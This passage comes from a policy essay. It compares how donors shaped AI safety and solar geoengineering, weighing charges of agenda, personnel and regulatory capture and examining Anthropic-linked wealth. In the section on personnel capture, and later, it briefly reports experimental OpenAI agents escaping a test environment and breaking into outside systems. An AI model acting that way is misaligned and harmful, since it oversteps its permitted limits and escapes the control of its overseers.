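In AI policy, public attention focused on the donors from the start. Within five months of its report on the fellows, Politico had also reported on RAND's part in the executive order and on lobbying by donor-funded safety groups. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described effective altruism as a network spreading through the government. In his September 2024 letter, Cruz linked RAND to what he called censorship of Americans' online speech and called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". That description was wrong, because the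 foundation's money came mainly from Facebook shares, though Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. His administration's stated reason, according to Fortune (2025), was that the order's burdensome requirements on companies would hold back innovation and threaten American leadership. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and industry groups had their own objections to the order. The attacks on RAND gave opponents a useful argument, but Trump would very likely have revoked the order anyway.

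The Trump administration later considered a formal government review of new AI models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This was closer to Alstott's third proposal than anything in Biden's order had been. Donor-backed groups had argued for such reviews for years and may have kept the idea in circulation. But the growing power of the models is a simpler explanation, since officials who had just undone the donors' main achievement were unlikely to be trying to help them.

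By 2026, solar geoengineering in the United States had lost most of its public money and faced new criminal penalties. AI safety had lost its main federal rule but still had a state law, a large group of trained specialists and an administration that was reconsidering testing. AI safety donors had spent more and had more left to show for it, but the two technologies also differed greatly in how widely they were used. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI systems, so politicians needed some policy on them, while they could ban or ignore solar geoengineering because nobody was using it.

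### Secrecy, elites or the subject itself?

Secrecy partly explains what happened in Alameda. People who learn about an experiment from a newspaper have good reason to wonder what else they haven't been told, and a favorable health review later may not reassure them much. But Harvard's experiment was cancelled even though the project was open about its donors.

Open Philanthropy published the amounts, dates and purposes of its AI grants, and Horizon published profiles of its fellows. Their critics relied on this material. Cruz's letter cites the foundation's grant pages in its footnotes, and the Washington Examiner took its examples of fellows' work from Horizon's profiles. In the short run, transparency seems to have supplied the evidence for hostile stories, but hiding the grants would surely have led to worse ones. The charge of secrecy has some force when applied to RAND's work on the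 draft order, which the public couldn't see. Administrations often ask outsiders for help in private, but an outside group that supplies text for a rule could say so when the rule comes out.

The donors' practice of working through small groups of experts and officials seems to explain the losses better than it explains the anger. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and Congress has to renew budget language every year. RAND's own researchers warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Few ordinary voters would have noticed if either field's programme disappeared. Donors had good reasons to start with experts, since the subjects were technical and few politicians were interested, but they were slow to seek support elsewhere.

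Most of the hostility to solar geoengineering is probably a reaction to the technology itself rather than to its donors. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023 after Make Sunsets, which has investors but no philanthropic backers, released balloons there without permission. The Sámi objections to Harvard's experiment were about interfering with nature, and would have applied to a government project too. Tennessee's legislators would probably have voted the same way if a public agency had paid for everything SilverLining did.

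With AI, the policy that donors seemed to support mattered more. Cruz attacked an order that regulated American companies, while Banks and other Republicans hosted fellows from the same network and wanted tighter limits on chips for China. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s with much less controversy, but Horizon started with one dominant donor who held strong views about AI. Commercial lobbying was far larger, with five technology companies spending nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's account, or about 24 times what Open Philanthropy put into that year's fellowship. But people expect companies to lobby for their own interests, and they are more suspicious of a billionaire who pays for impartial expertise because they can't easily tell whether it is impartial.

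Solar geoengineering's funders have responded to their losses by organising more, though still mostly among themselves. In October 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy, a two-year-old nonprofit, brought together more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders from six continents for three days in Reykjavik. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that the attendees remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Joshua Elliott, the nonprofit's chief scientist, told Heatmap that the world had passed every reasonable limit within which existing climate policy could lead to a safe future, and called Trump's second election "such a nail in the coffin".

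Elliott gave an interview about the meeting, so it was not strictly secret, and keeping reporters out was sensible if scientists wanted to criticise their funders. But the field had already lost an experiment because a city felt left out, and it then held its largest debate about money and deployment in private. Segall and Margetts, who thank Elliott for shaping their thinking, want donors to follow the meeting with millions of dollars for government capacity. Open Philanthropy followed much the same plan with CSET, Horizon and RAND. Reporters have already covered that funding and could cover geoengineering donors in the same way.

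## Are the charges of capture justified?

Critics of both fields say that donors have "captured" them, but the word covers at least four complaints. Agenda capture means that donors decide which questions researchers ask. Personnel capture means that people from a single network hold most of the influential posts. Regulatory capture means that companies get rules that suit them and hurt their competitors. The fourth complaint is that private donors are steering a decision that belongs to everybody, which would be illegitimate even if they were wise and left their grantees alone.

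A fact that supports one charge may have no bearing on the others.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda capture | Topics change when the main donor changes; grantees drop questions or soften findings | Researchers without the donor's money ask the same questions and get similar answers |
| Personnel capture | Equally qualified outsiders rarely get the posts; insiders act together once they have them | Open hiring; appointees who disagree with each other |
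| Regulatory capture | Rules cost established companies less than their rivals, and those companies push for them | Established companies fight the rules; small firms are exempt |
| Illegitimacy | The people affected have no say, and private money changes the outcome | Public bodies approved the work, or would have done the same without donors |

### Do donors choose the questions?

Many opponents of solar geoengineering suspect that oil companies are behind it. In *Whose climate intervention?*, Surprise and Sapinski concluded that the main funders' money did not come from fossil fuels. Both oppose the technology. In a reply to geoengineering researchers who had criticised the study, they called themselves broadly Marxist and suggested that the researchers should welcome such a finding from opponents.

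*Economic interests and ideologies behind solar geoengineering research in the United States* is a summary for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign against the technology. It covers seven organisations that had each funded at least two solar geoengineering projects in the United States, including Open Philanthropy, Bill Gates's fund and the Environmental Defense Fund. It traces the links, which sociologists call interlocks, between these organisations and the companies on whose boards any of their 91 directors also sat. Its reasoning is that boards choose a foundation's main causes, so the links should reveal which parts of the economy the foundation is closest to.

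| Sector | Interlocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, investment and real estate | 24 | 38.7% |
| Commercial, advisory and other services | 15 | 24.2% |
| Technology and communications | 12 | 19.4% |
| Other industry with indirect ties to fossil fuels | 6 | 9.7% |
| Carbon-intensive industry | 4 | 6.5% |
| Fossil fuel extraction and distribution | 1 | 1.6% |

Technology has 20 of the 62 links if the sector includes finance and consulting firms that mainly serve technology companies. Surprise and Sapinski also found 11 billionaires or billionaire-founded charities among the field's funders, and only one of those fortunes came from fossil fuels. They conclude that solar geoengineering could become a compromise between the oil industry and "climate capitalists" in technology and finance, because it would allow time for a slow transition that leaves the economic system intact.

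The counts are useful, but they can't support that much, mainly because the study has no comparison group. Foundations that pay for museums or malaria nets may have just as many directors from finance and technology, in which case the links don't explain why these seven chose solar geoengineering. Pooling the directors also weights organisations by the size of their boards rather than their budgets. Gates was the biggest individual funder at the time, and some of his money went through a fund that two scientists ran.

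One of them, Ken Caldeira, objected on a geoengineering mailing list that he and David Keith had made its grants without consulting Gates or anyone who worked for him. If so, Gates chose the people but not the projects, which is some evidence against agenda capture. Another researcher, who signed as Daniele, complained that the study's table wrongly showed SilverLining funding GeoMIP, a project that compares climate models. The authors acknowledged that small mistakes were possible, and the table's March 2023 version corrects both points. It still lists $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy for Harvard, while Good Ventures lists $2.5 million. The $2 million difference equals the 2017 grant to SRMGI.

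A dispute about definitions matters more than these errors. Janos Pasztor, who ran the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative, wrote that his organisation took no position on the technology and that its original funder had also supported strong opponents. Surprise and Sapinski answered that starting high-level conversations about governance advances solar geoengineering even if the organiser claims to be neutral. This may sometimes be true, and Open Philanthropy had the same worry. But on this definition, funding almost anything except opposition would confirm the charge.

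Other critics wanted donors to fund this kind of work. GiveWell's *A conversation with Clive Hamilton on December 16, 2013* (2013) records Alexander Berger's interview with Hamilton, an Australian ethicist who had just published a book against climate engineering. Hamilton said he did not oppose more research if it was transparent and publicly accountable. He thought donors should put governance first, to make a powerful lobby for the technology less likely. Open Philanthropy's first two grants, to SRMGI and American University, roughly matched his advice, but Surprise and Sapinski's table lists both as support for solar geoengineering.

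Sanborn and Sapinski's 2026 sequel, for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, makes a stronger claim about technology money. Of 33 private funders, more than half began with technology fortunes and another fifth with venture capital profits. But these shares don't reflect how much each funder spent or committed. Simons and Quadrature, which together account for about half of all philanthropic spending and commitments, both got their wealth from finance.

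Sanborn and Sapinski suggest that technology billionaires, some of them consciously, support solar geoengineering to protect their wealth from rapid decarbonisation. In a footnote to their report, they say that the data cannot reveal funders' beliefs or intentions. In a later summary for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, they offer quotations as evidence of motive, including a 2024 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the world needs far more energy and will probably need geoengineering as a stopgap. This is the clearest statement of the motive they describe, but Altman is not on their list of the field's main private funders.

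Solar geoengineering could still be receiving oil money that nobody has detected. SRM360 has found no evidence that fossil fuel interests fund the field, but it warns that some organisations have not fully disclosed their funders. Its data also exclude organisations that do only a little work on the subject, so a general think tank with oil money could publish on it without being counted. Some cases also depend on what counts as oil money, since Sanborn and Sapinski describe the fortune behind Quadrature as coming from investments in "high tech and fossil fuels".

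SRM360's *Governance and Funding* names two large donors to solar geoengineering, Quadrature and the LAD Climate Fund, as SRM360's own supporters. It finds no cause for concern about oil money, and Surprise and Sapinski, who have the opposite sympathies, reach nearly the same conclusion, so SRM360's funding is not a good reason to distrust the finding.

Critics depend on foundations too. The Böll Foundation has paid for other groups' campaigns against geoengineering since 2010, and it supported *The Case Against Climate Geoengineering* (2017), by Biofuelwatch, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and ETC Group. However, the academics behind the non-use campaign say in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Funding Transparency* that they rely on volunteers and currently take no money from anyone. A funder's opinions don't by themselves discredit the work it pays for. The Böll report clearly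 has value, because it gathers public records that anyone can check, and in March 2026 the foundation corrected the report's mistaken statement that two groups did not list their funders.

Better evidence of agenda capture would be a conclusion that only donor-funded researchers reach. Surprise and Sapinski cite as evidence a chapter that Keith wrote with John Deutch, a former CIA director who has sat on the boards of Citigroup and an oil services company. Keith and Deutch estimated that solar geoengineering might cost under $20 billion a year and prevent damage worth 100 times as much. Opponents also accept that it would be cheap, but they consider this a danger because a few countries could afford to go ahead alone. Keith and Deutch's critics object instead to the assumption that climate policy should protect economic growth, which many economists with no geoengineering donors share.

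In AI safety, academic critics say that the donors' philosophy has determined which dangers count. In their study of the field's "epistemic culture", Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the same community trains newcomers, produces the research and judges it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, went further in 2024, arguing that the people racing to build human-level AI and the people warning about it share a family of utopian ideologies with roots in eugenics, and that both groups draw attention away from the harm AI systems already do.

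Ahmed and colleagues describe a real weakness. If reviewers, prize judges and grantmakers all come from one community, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gebru and Torres's claim about distraction is harder to support, at least for money. When Open Philanthropy chose AI safety, the other candidates were pandemics and solar geoengineering, and nothing suggests that the money would otherwise have gone to research on biased algorithms. Politicians' attention is scarcer, but Biden's executive order had sections on civil rights and workers as well as on safety.

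The charge of agenda capture is partly right in both fields. Donors have changed which subjects get studied, as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding work on digital minds. There is no comparable evidence that they have changed researchers' findings.

### Does one network fill the posts?

Hamilton made the personnel charge against solar geoengineering in his book *Earthmasters*, using the journalist Eli Kintisch's word "geoclique" for Keith and Caldeira. In the extract Crikey published, he says the two scientists dominated virtually every inquiry into the subject. They had taught Gates about climate change and managed the research money he gave. Gates had invested in Keith's company, which captures carbon dioxide from the air. Caldeira was an inventor at Intellectual Ventures, another firm Gates had invested in. It had a design for a hose, held up by blimps, that would spray sulphate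 into the sky.

Some details were wrong. Hamilton wrote that Gates had invested in a company called Silver Lining, and Caldeira replied that no such investment existed. He and Keith had made a grant to test a nozzle indoors, on condition that the funders could not profit from it. *Reply to Ken Caldeira* (Hamilton, 2013) defended the claim by citing a newspaper report that Silver Lining, "a research body", had received $300,000 from Gates, but that describes a gift to researchers rather than an investment in a company.

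Hamilton also complained that ExxonMobil had influenced a 2007 NASA report because one of its scientists attended the workshop behind it. David Hawkins, who was there and had spent much of his career fighting Exxon's positions, objected to explaining a report's findings by a participant's employer. He thought Caldeira had invited people he knew who understood the subject. That is a fair answer to the claim about Exxon, but inviting acquaintances can also create a clique unintentionally.

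The description fitted solar geoengineering fairly well in 2013 but fits much less well now. Sanborn and Sapinski counted 166 organisations that received money for the work between 2020 and 2025, including 13 in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 30 in Asia and Oceania. Two people could not dominate a field of that size, although a few donors still might.

The AI safety network is larger and closer to power, as the careers of people from CSET and RAND show. The most detailed recent accusation comes from the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang 2026) alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown and used three events that summer and autumn to promote it. First, in July, OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems.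 A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Finally, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at the risks.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter. Wang links one of Guidelight's leaders to the network through a talk at an effective altruism conference in 2016, a job at Longview Philanthropy, and an advisory role at a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The other leader had worked for an institute founded by Jason Crawford. Wang calls Crawford an effective altruist, but he is much better known as an advocate of faster technological progress, so Wang's test for belonging to the network seems rather loose.

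These links make it likely that the organisers knew each other and shared a worldview, but they don't show that a plan existed before July. Evidence of such a plan would be messages or drafts from before the OpenAI incident, which the donors didn't cause. The letter also named the two nonprofits openly, and its signatories worked for companies that pay far better than any foundation.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, gives a similar account of the resignation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was an effective altruist before he was an AI researcher and had made up his mind before he joined the companies. Part of the evidence is a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon reportedly received from Good Ventures in 2022, though Goertzel calls the exact figure online gossip. Even if the figure is right, the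 scholarship is weak evidence that anyone bought Coxon's opinions, because he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, and they were presumably worth much more. Goertzel accepts that the fear seems heartfelt.

Donors to AI safety mostly seem to have found people who already agreed with them and helped those people into good positions. This is still personnel capture if outsiders with different views can't get similar help, and a 2024 survey of effective altruists suggests a narrow group: 75% were white, 69% were male, 70% leaned left, and the average age was 32 (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The charge is stronger for AI safety than for solar geoengineering, but the Horizon fellows are evidence against it, since they disagreed with each other about policy and took direction from politicians of both parties.

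### Do the rules favour incumbents?

Solar geoengineering has few rules to capture and no established industry to benefit. Hamilton warned that patents could give a company control of a technology on which the whole climate might depend, and that an industry, once it existed, would point to lost jobs and investments to resist any attempt to stop deployment. Stardust is the first company large enough to make this a practical question. So far, however, the most important new laws in the United States have been bans.

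David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made regulatory capture the main charge in AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Axios reported that he used the phrase again in late 2026 about a proposal from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing at the leading companies.

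Sacks has a familiar mechanism in mind, in which the cost of complying with a rule burdens small companies more than large ones. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, to take an invented figure, a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it and a start-up with $100 million would lose 10%. The large company might accept the cost to get rid of the competitor. But the rules that donor-backed groups have promoted mostly exempt small developers. The reporting duties in Biden's order began at a threshold that a start-up could reach only by spending a great deal on computing, and the California law covers large developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the first California bill, which is hard to explain if it was designed to protect them.

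Regulation could still hurt companies just below the leaders, which would have to take on its costs as they caught up. Anthropic might also gain from rules that it already follows voluntarily. Wang's article traces some of the company's political spending. Anthropic is the main funder of the advocacy group Public First, which supplies most of the money for a political action committee. Anthropic also ranks first or second among the contributors to two members of Congress, one from each party, who introduced AI safety bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But such rankings usually include donations from a company's employees, and both bills would restrict Anthropic too.

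This is evidence about a company's lobbying, which deserves the same scrutiny as any other company's. It has little bearing on Coefficient Giving or the other foundations unless they share the company's financial interests. Some may, and their holdings deserve separate treatment. Judging by the rules adopted so far, the case for regulatory capture by donors is weak.

Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026). He argues that people who really feared human extinction would accept almost any measure that might prevent it, even one with bad side effects. Chemotherapy, for example, destroys healthy cells, and firefighters knock down walls to contain a fire. He thinks AI safety advocates should likewise be willing to give up some of their preferred policies.

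Hauser's argument is a good test of sincerity, but a person can fear extinction and still oppose a blunt measure, perhaps because it would move AI development to another country or lose the support of politicians whose votes matter later. A better test would be to list the measures most likely to slow AI development, identify which ones donor-funded groups opposed, and compare the groups' reasons with the donors' investments. If the groups consistently rejected the measures that would cost their donors most, Hauser would have strong evidence of agenda capture.

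Hauser and Sacks could both be right if rules were strict enough to burden smaller rivals but mild enough for Anthropic to tolerate. Biden's order was mild enough, but its high threshold kept it from burdening small companies.

### Who gave the donors the right?

The most developed argument about legitimacy comes from opponents of solar geoengineering. In January 2022, more than 60 scholars called for an International Non-Use Agreement, and the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign now has more than 640 academic supporters. Governments that joined would make five commitments:

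- No public money for developing the technology.
- No outdoor experiments on their territory.
- No patents.
- No deployment, even if someone else develops the technology.
- No support for it as a policy option in international bodies.

Biermann, Oomen and colleagues argue in *Solar geoengineering* that nobody can govern the technology fairly in the present political system. In their view, countries would have to agree on how much to cool the planet, where, for how long, and who pays for any harm. Poor countries have the most to lose, so a fair system would give them real control, including a collective veto. But the UN General Assembly has no power to enforce such decisions, and the Security Council gives a veto to five countries, most of them rich. The United States and Russia would be unlikely to accept one vote per country. Biermann and colleagues also say that consulting poorer countries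 is not enough, so even a donor as careful as the Degrees Initiative would not meet their standard.

This is a serious argument about deployment, but it is only partly about donors. It would apply equally if governments paid for all the research, and the British government has no more of a mandate from Bangladesh than the Simons Foundation does. The campaign's launch text, *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, mentions philanthropists as possible supporters of a few powerful countries acting without everyone else's consent. Those countries are also the least likely to sign the agreement. Biermann and colleagues reply that a broad coalition of other countries would make the technology disreputable enough to lose its funding.

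The first of the five commitments could make private influence worse. Researchers have asked for public money for years. Hamilton complained in 2013 that every inquiry called for large amounts of it, and he criticised Caldeira for accepting money from Gates while saying that the public should fund all such research. But Caldeira could not spend public money that governments had not offered. Sevier, a businessman on the same mailing list, advised researchers to take money where they found it and publish everything.

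According to Legal Planet's *Should There Be a 'Non-Use' Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?*, some researchers fear that the agreement would amount to a ban on publicly funded research. Biermann and colleagues say it would not restrict ordinary climate research. They also want foundations to promise not to fund the technology's development, but that promise would be voluntary, unlike the limits on national funding agencies. If governments signed and foundations ignored the appeal, donors would control a larger share of the remaining research. The bans on patents and outdoor experiments would also restrict private projects, so they seem the better part of the proposal for anyone mainly worried about private power.

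Governments have taken one collective position. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should go ahead until there was an adequate scientific basis and effective international control. They made an exception for small, controlled studies and reaffirmed the decision in 2024. This is a more practical test of legitimacy than whether the whole world has consented. Computer modelling, which makes up about two-thirds of the research grants Sanborn and Sapinski found, passes easily. Outdoor experiments are more doubtful, but Sanborn and Sapinski found that only government agencies funded them between 2020 and 2025. Their data seem to omit the Alameda experiment, which SilverLining said was funded by philanthropy, but private donors have clearly not been the main source of money for the most contested work.

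The Simons Foundation's stated aim also fits the 2010 decision. Its president, David Spergel, told Scientific American that the foundation was funding basic research to help the public weigh the technology's potential benefits and drawbacks. That is an appropriate aim for a donor to state, but the foundation should be judged by whether it funds research on the harms as willingly as research on the benefits.

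In AI, the complaint about legitimacy has come mostly from the Trump administration. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and senior Pentagon official Emil Michael called its ideology dangerous. Forlini describes these attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they turn into legislation.

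The obvious reply is that the worries are widespread. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. Effective altruists are far too few to make up much of that 63%. The poll doesn't show where people got the idea, though, and donors have paid for some of the research and publicity behind it. Polls from countries where these donors have spent nothing would be more convincing. Still, leaders of AI companies have warned the public about the dangers, and break-ins by the companies' AI agents made the news without foundation help.

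The charge of illegitimacy is also weaker in AI because privately funded companies already decide how fast the technology develops, without the public's consent. If AI safety donors withdrew, those decisions would be no more democratic, and fewer people outside the companies would have the time and expertise to question them. In solar geoengineering, by contrast, the donors' withdrawal would slow the technology itself, so it matters more that they are unelected.

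### Opposite accusations from the same facts

Critics of solar geoengineering accuse donors of promoting a dangerous technology. Most critics of AI safety accuse donors of obstructing a useful one or distracting people from its real harms. Both groups point to the same pattern, in which a few very rich people from technology and finance pay for most of the work and the recipients know one another. Because this pattern fits both accusations equally well, it can't show which is true. It is a reason to look for further evidence, such as a suppressed finding, a rule that enriches a donor or a better candidate who was passed over.

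Critics of both fields cite Coefficient Giving, which makes it a useful test of their claims. Sanborn and Sapinski list it among the technology fortunes that fund solar geoengineering, and argue that such funders want to keep burning energy for AI and other growing industries. Wang and Trump's officials see the same network as a threat to the growth of AI. A donor who wanted solar geoengineering so that AI could expand would be unlikely to spend about $400 million a year on AI safety, a field whose members keep asking for AI to slow down. At least one of these accounts must be wrong about what Moskovitz and Tuna want. The amounts suggest that it is the one about solar geoengineering, since Coefficient has given that field less than $17 million in more than ten years.

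## What changes when safety donors' wealth comes from AI companies?

Simons and Quadrature made their money in finance, and what happens to solar geoengineering is unlikely to make either much richer or poorer. Several AI safety donors, by contrast, invested early in Anthropic, and the field's next big donors will probably be the founders and staff of AI companies. The money available for scrutinizing those companies would then grow with their value.

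This was partly true from the start, because Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune comes from Meta, which also builds advanced AI. But Meta's main business is advertising, whereas Anthropic's value depends entirely on AI.

### From a gift to a shareholding

Moskovitz's money first reached a leading AI company as a donation. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, serving until 2021. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

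Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to former employees, the founders mainly thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. The founders included Dario Amodei, who had once advised Open Philanthropy, and his sister Daniela, who is married to Karnofsky. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and attended board meetings as a non-voting observer.

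He invested alongside other safety donors. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic also named Eric Schmidt and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic among the investors. All four are behind grantmakers on Manifund's list of AI safety funders. Their 2021 investments don't show what they hold today.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic at about the same time. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which made the stake worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals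 should slow down.

After the transfer, a higher share price no longer makes the couple richer, but it still gives the nonprofit more to give away, so anyone who expects a grant from it has some interest in Anthropic's success. Outsiders can't identify those people while the nonprofit's name is secret. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, says the nonprofit is Good Ventures, and that the shares grew in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now make up most of its portfolio. The couple have not confirmed this. If the nonprofit is a private foundation, its annual tax return should eventually show whether Bass is right.

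FTX, the field's other large donor of the period, also invested in Anthropic, putting in $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold shares in Anthropic for $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers. If FTX had survived, the two biggest sources of money for AI safety would both have owned large stakes in the same AI company.

### The next donors

Much more money may be on its way from the same companies.

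| Source | What it has promised or owns | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, to give away | $112 billion at the listing price |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | $75 billion at the listing price |
| Anthropic's employees | Personal gifts of shares, which the company matches | No reliable figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI, as of October 2025 | $130 billion at that time |

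Little of the Anthropic money is available yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic matches their gifts with Class N shares, which earn the same profits as ordinary shares but carry no general vote. A charity that kept matched shares would therefore depend on Anthropic's success without gaining a say in how it behaves.

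The OpenAI Foundation is already spending, and plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. It is a shareholder in OpenAI and gets nearly all its wealth from the company, but it is also supposed to restrain it. State attorneys general require the foundation to focus on safety and security, and it can veto the company's decisions on those subjects, according to a commentator interviewed by Fortune (2026). The same commentator thought OpenAI might ask to change these terms if they got in the way of a stock market listing.

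In a September 2026 interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger put the likely effect on American philanthropy at roughly $40 billion a year, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. That would be only about 6% of the record $617 billion Americans gave in 2025.

Berger was rounding up an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She added the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation to those of Anthropic's founders and employees, got about $370 billion, and assumed these donors would spend 10% a year, or $37 billion. *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites a separate estimate that starts from $300 billion and arrives at $30 billion a year, also 10%.

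The 10% annual spending rate is the weakest part of both estimates. American private foundations must distribute only about 5% of their assets each year, and donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that many of these employees are likely to use, have no minimum. At 5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year. Ransohoff also thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if share prices double and donors spend faster. At the 10% rate, doubling would bring giving to $74 billion, so donors would have to spend about 13.5% a year to reach $100 billion.

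It is also unclear how much of this would go to AI safety. Donors connected to the AI industry gave about $40 million to farm animal causes in the first seven months of 2026, and anti-poverty charities are preparing for gifts too. But the AI safety field is small enough that even a minor share would greatly increase its funding. If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, it would match all the funding Manifund expects the field to receive in 2026.

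*Misanthropic Altruism* (Pirate Wires, 2026) predicts that the new donors will turn to a few effective altruist organisations, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview, and make them very powerful. Berger says he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", and that nobody knows how big it will become because Anthropic's donors are many separate individuals. If these donors choose for themselves, many more people will decide where the field's money goes, but most of their wealth will still be in the same one or two companies.

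### What a fall in the shares would do

A hypothetical foundation has $10 billion, half of it in one AI company, and gives away 10% of its assets every year. If the company's shares fall 60% and the foundation's other assets hold their value, the $5 billion stake shrinks to $2 billion and the foundation has $7 billion left. Its assets have fallen 30%, so its annual grants also fall 30%, from $1 billion to $700 million.

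| Share of assets in the AI company | Assets after a 60% fall | Grants at 10% | Cut in grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.0 billion | $400 million | 60% |
| 50% | $7.0 billion | $700 million | 30% |
| 25% | $8.5 billion | $850 million | 15% |
| 10% | $9.4 billion | $940 million | 6% |

The OpenAI Foundation's position is close to the top row. If Bass is right about Good Ventures, it belongs between the first two rows, although Moskovitz and Tuna may have money outside Good Ventures that they could add.

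If the other half of the portfolio were in technology companies that fell 20% at the same time, the total loss would rise to 40%. A foundation doesn't have to cut its grants immediately, though. If it gave 10% of its average assets over the past three years, it would give $900 million in the first year after the crash, $800 million in the second and $700 million in the third, which would give grantees time to look for other money. It could also keep giving $1 billion, but it would use up its assets faster.

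Large price swings are plausible. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and nine days later Nolan reported that it had fallen closer to $1 trillion. By 4 December, according to Fortune, the shares were about 45% above the offer price. A fund with half its money in Anthropic at the offer price would have grown by more than a fifth in about two weeks.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI will shrink just as the need for checking grows. The budget would shrink for any donor who hasn't diversified, but whether the need grows depends on why the shares fall. A serious accident would make outside checks more urgent, but if investors decided that AI was less powerful than they had thought, the need might shrink too. A price war may be more worrying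 if revenues collapse while the systems keep improving, because companies would be tempted to cut their own safety work just as donors cut their funding.

### Do safety groups protect Anthropic?

Losing money when Anthropic's shares fall is a form of financial exposure, and Bass and other critics say this exposure biases the field. Crozier (2026) makes a version of this charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. In Bass's version, Anthropic shares fund METR, which tests AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who write about AI. Bass argues that the journalists frighten the public, the public demands regulation, METR becomes part of the regulatory system, and Anthropic benefits. In this account, nobody involved can afford to stop, because they would all lose their funding if Anthropic failed.

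The link to METR is weaker than Bass claims. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and the long list of supporters on its website includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, though, and does include several indirect connections. METR has received money from Schmidt Sciences and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money and now some of Moskovitz's. Its other backers include some with no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR could probably survive a crash in Anthropic's shares, though it might have to shrink.

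METR has also tightened its rules as AI employees have become richer. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from AI company employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by or at the direction of an employee of a leading AI company. METR's *Why donate?* repeats this rule. The rule is expensive because METR competes with those companies for staff and is turning away some of the people most likely to support it. The rule may also fail to exclude all of this money, since an Anthropic employee could give to a pooled fund whose managers then chose METR without the employee's direction.

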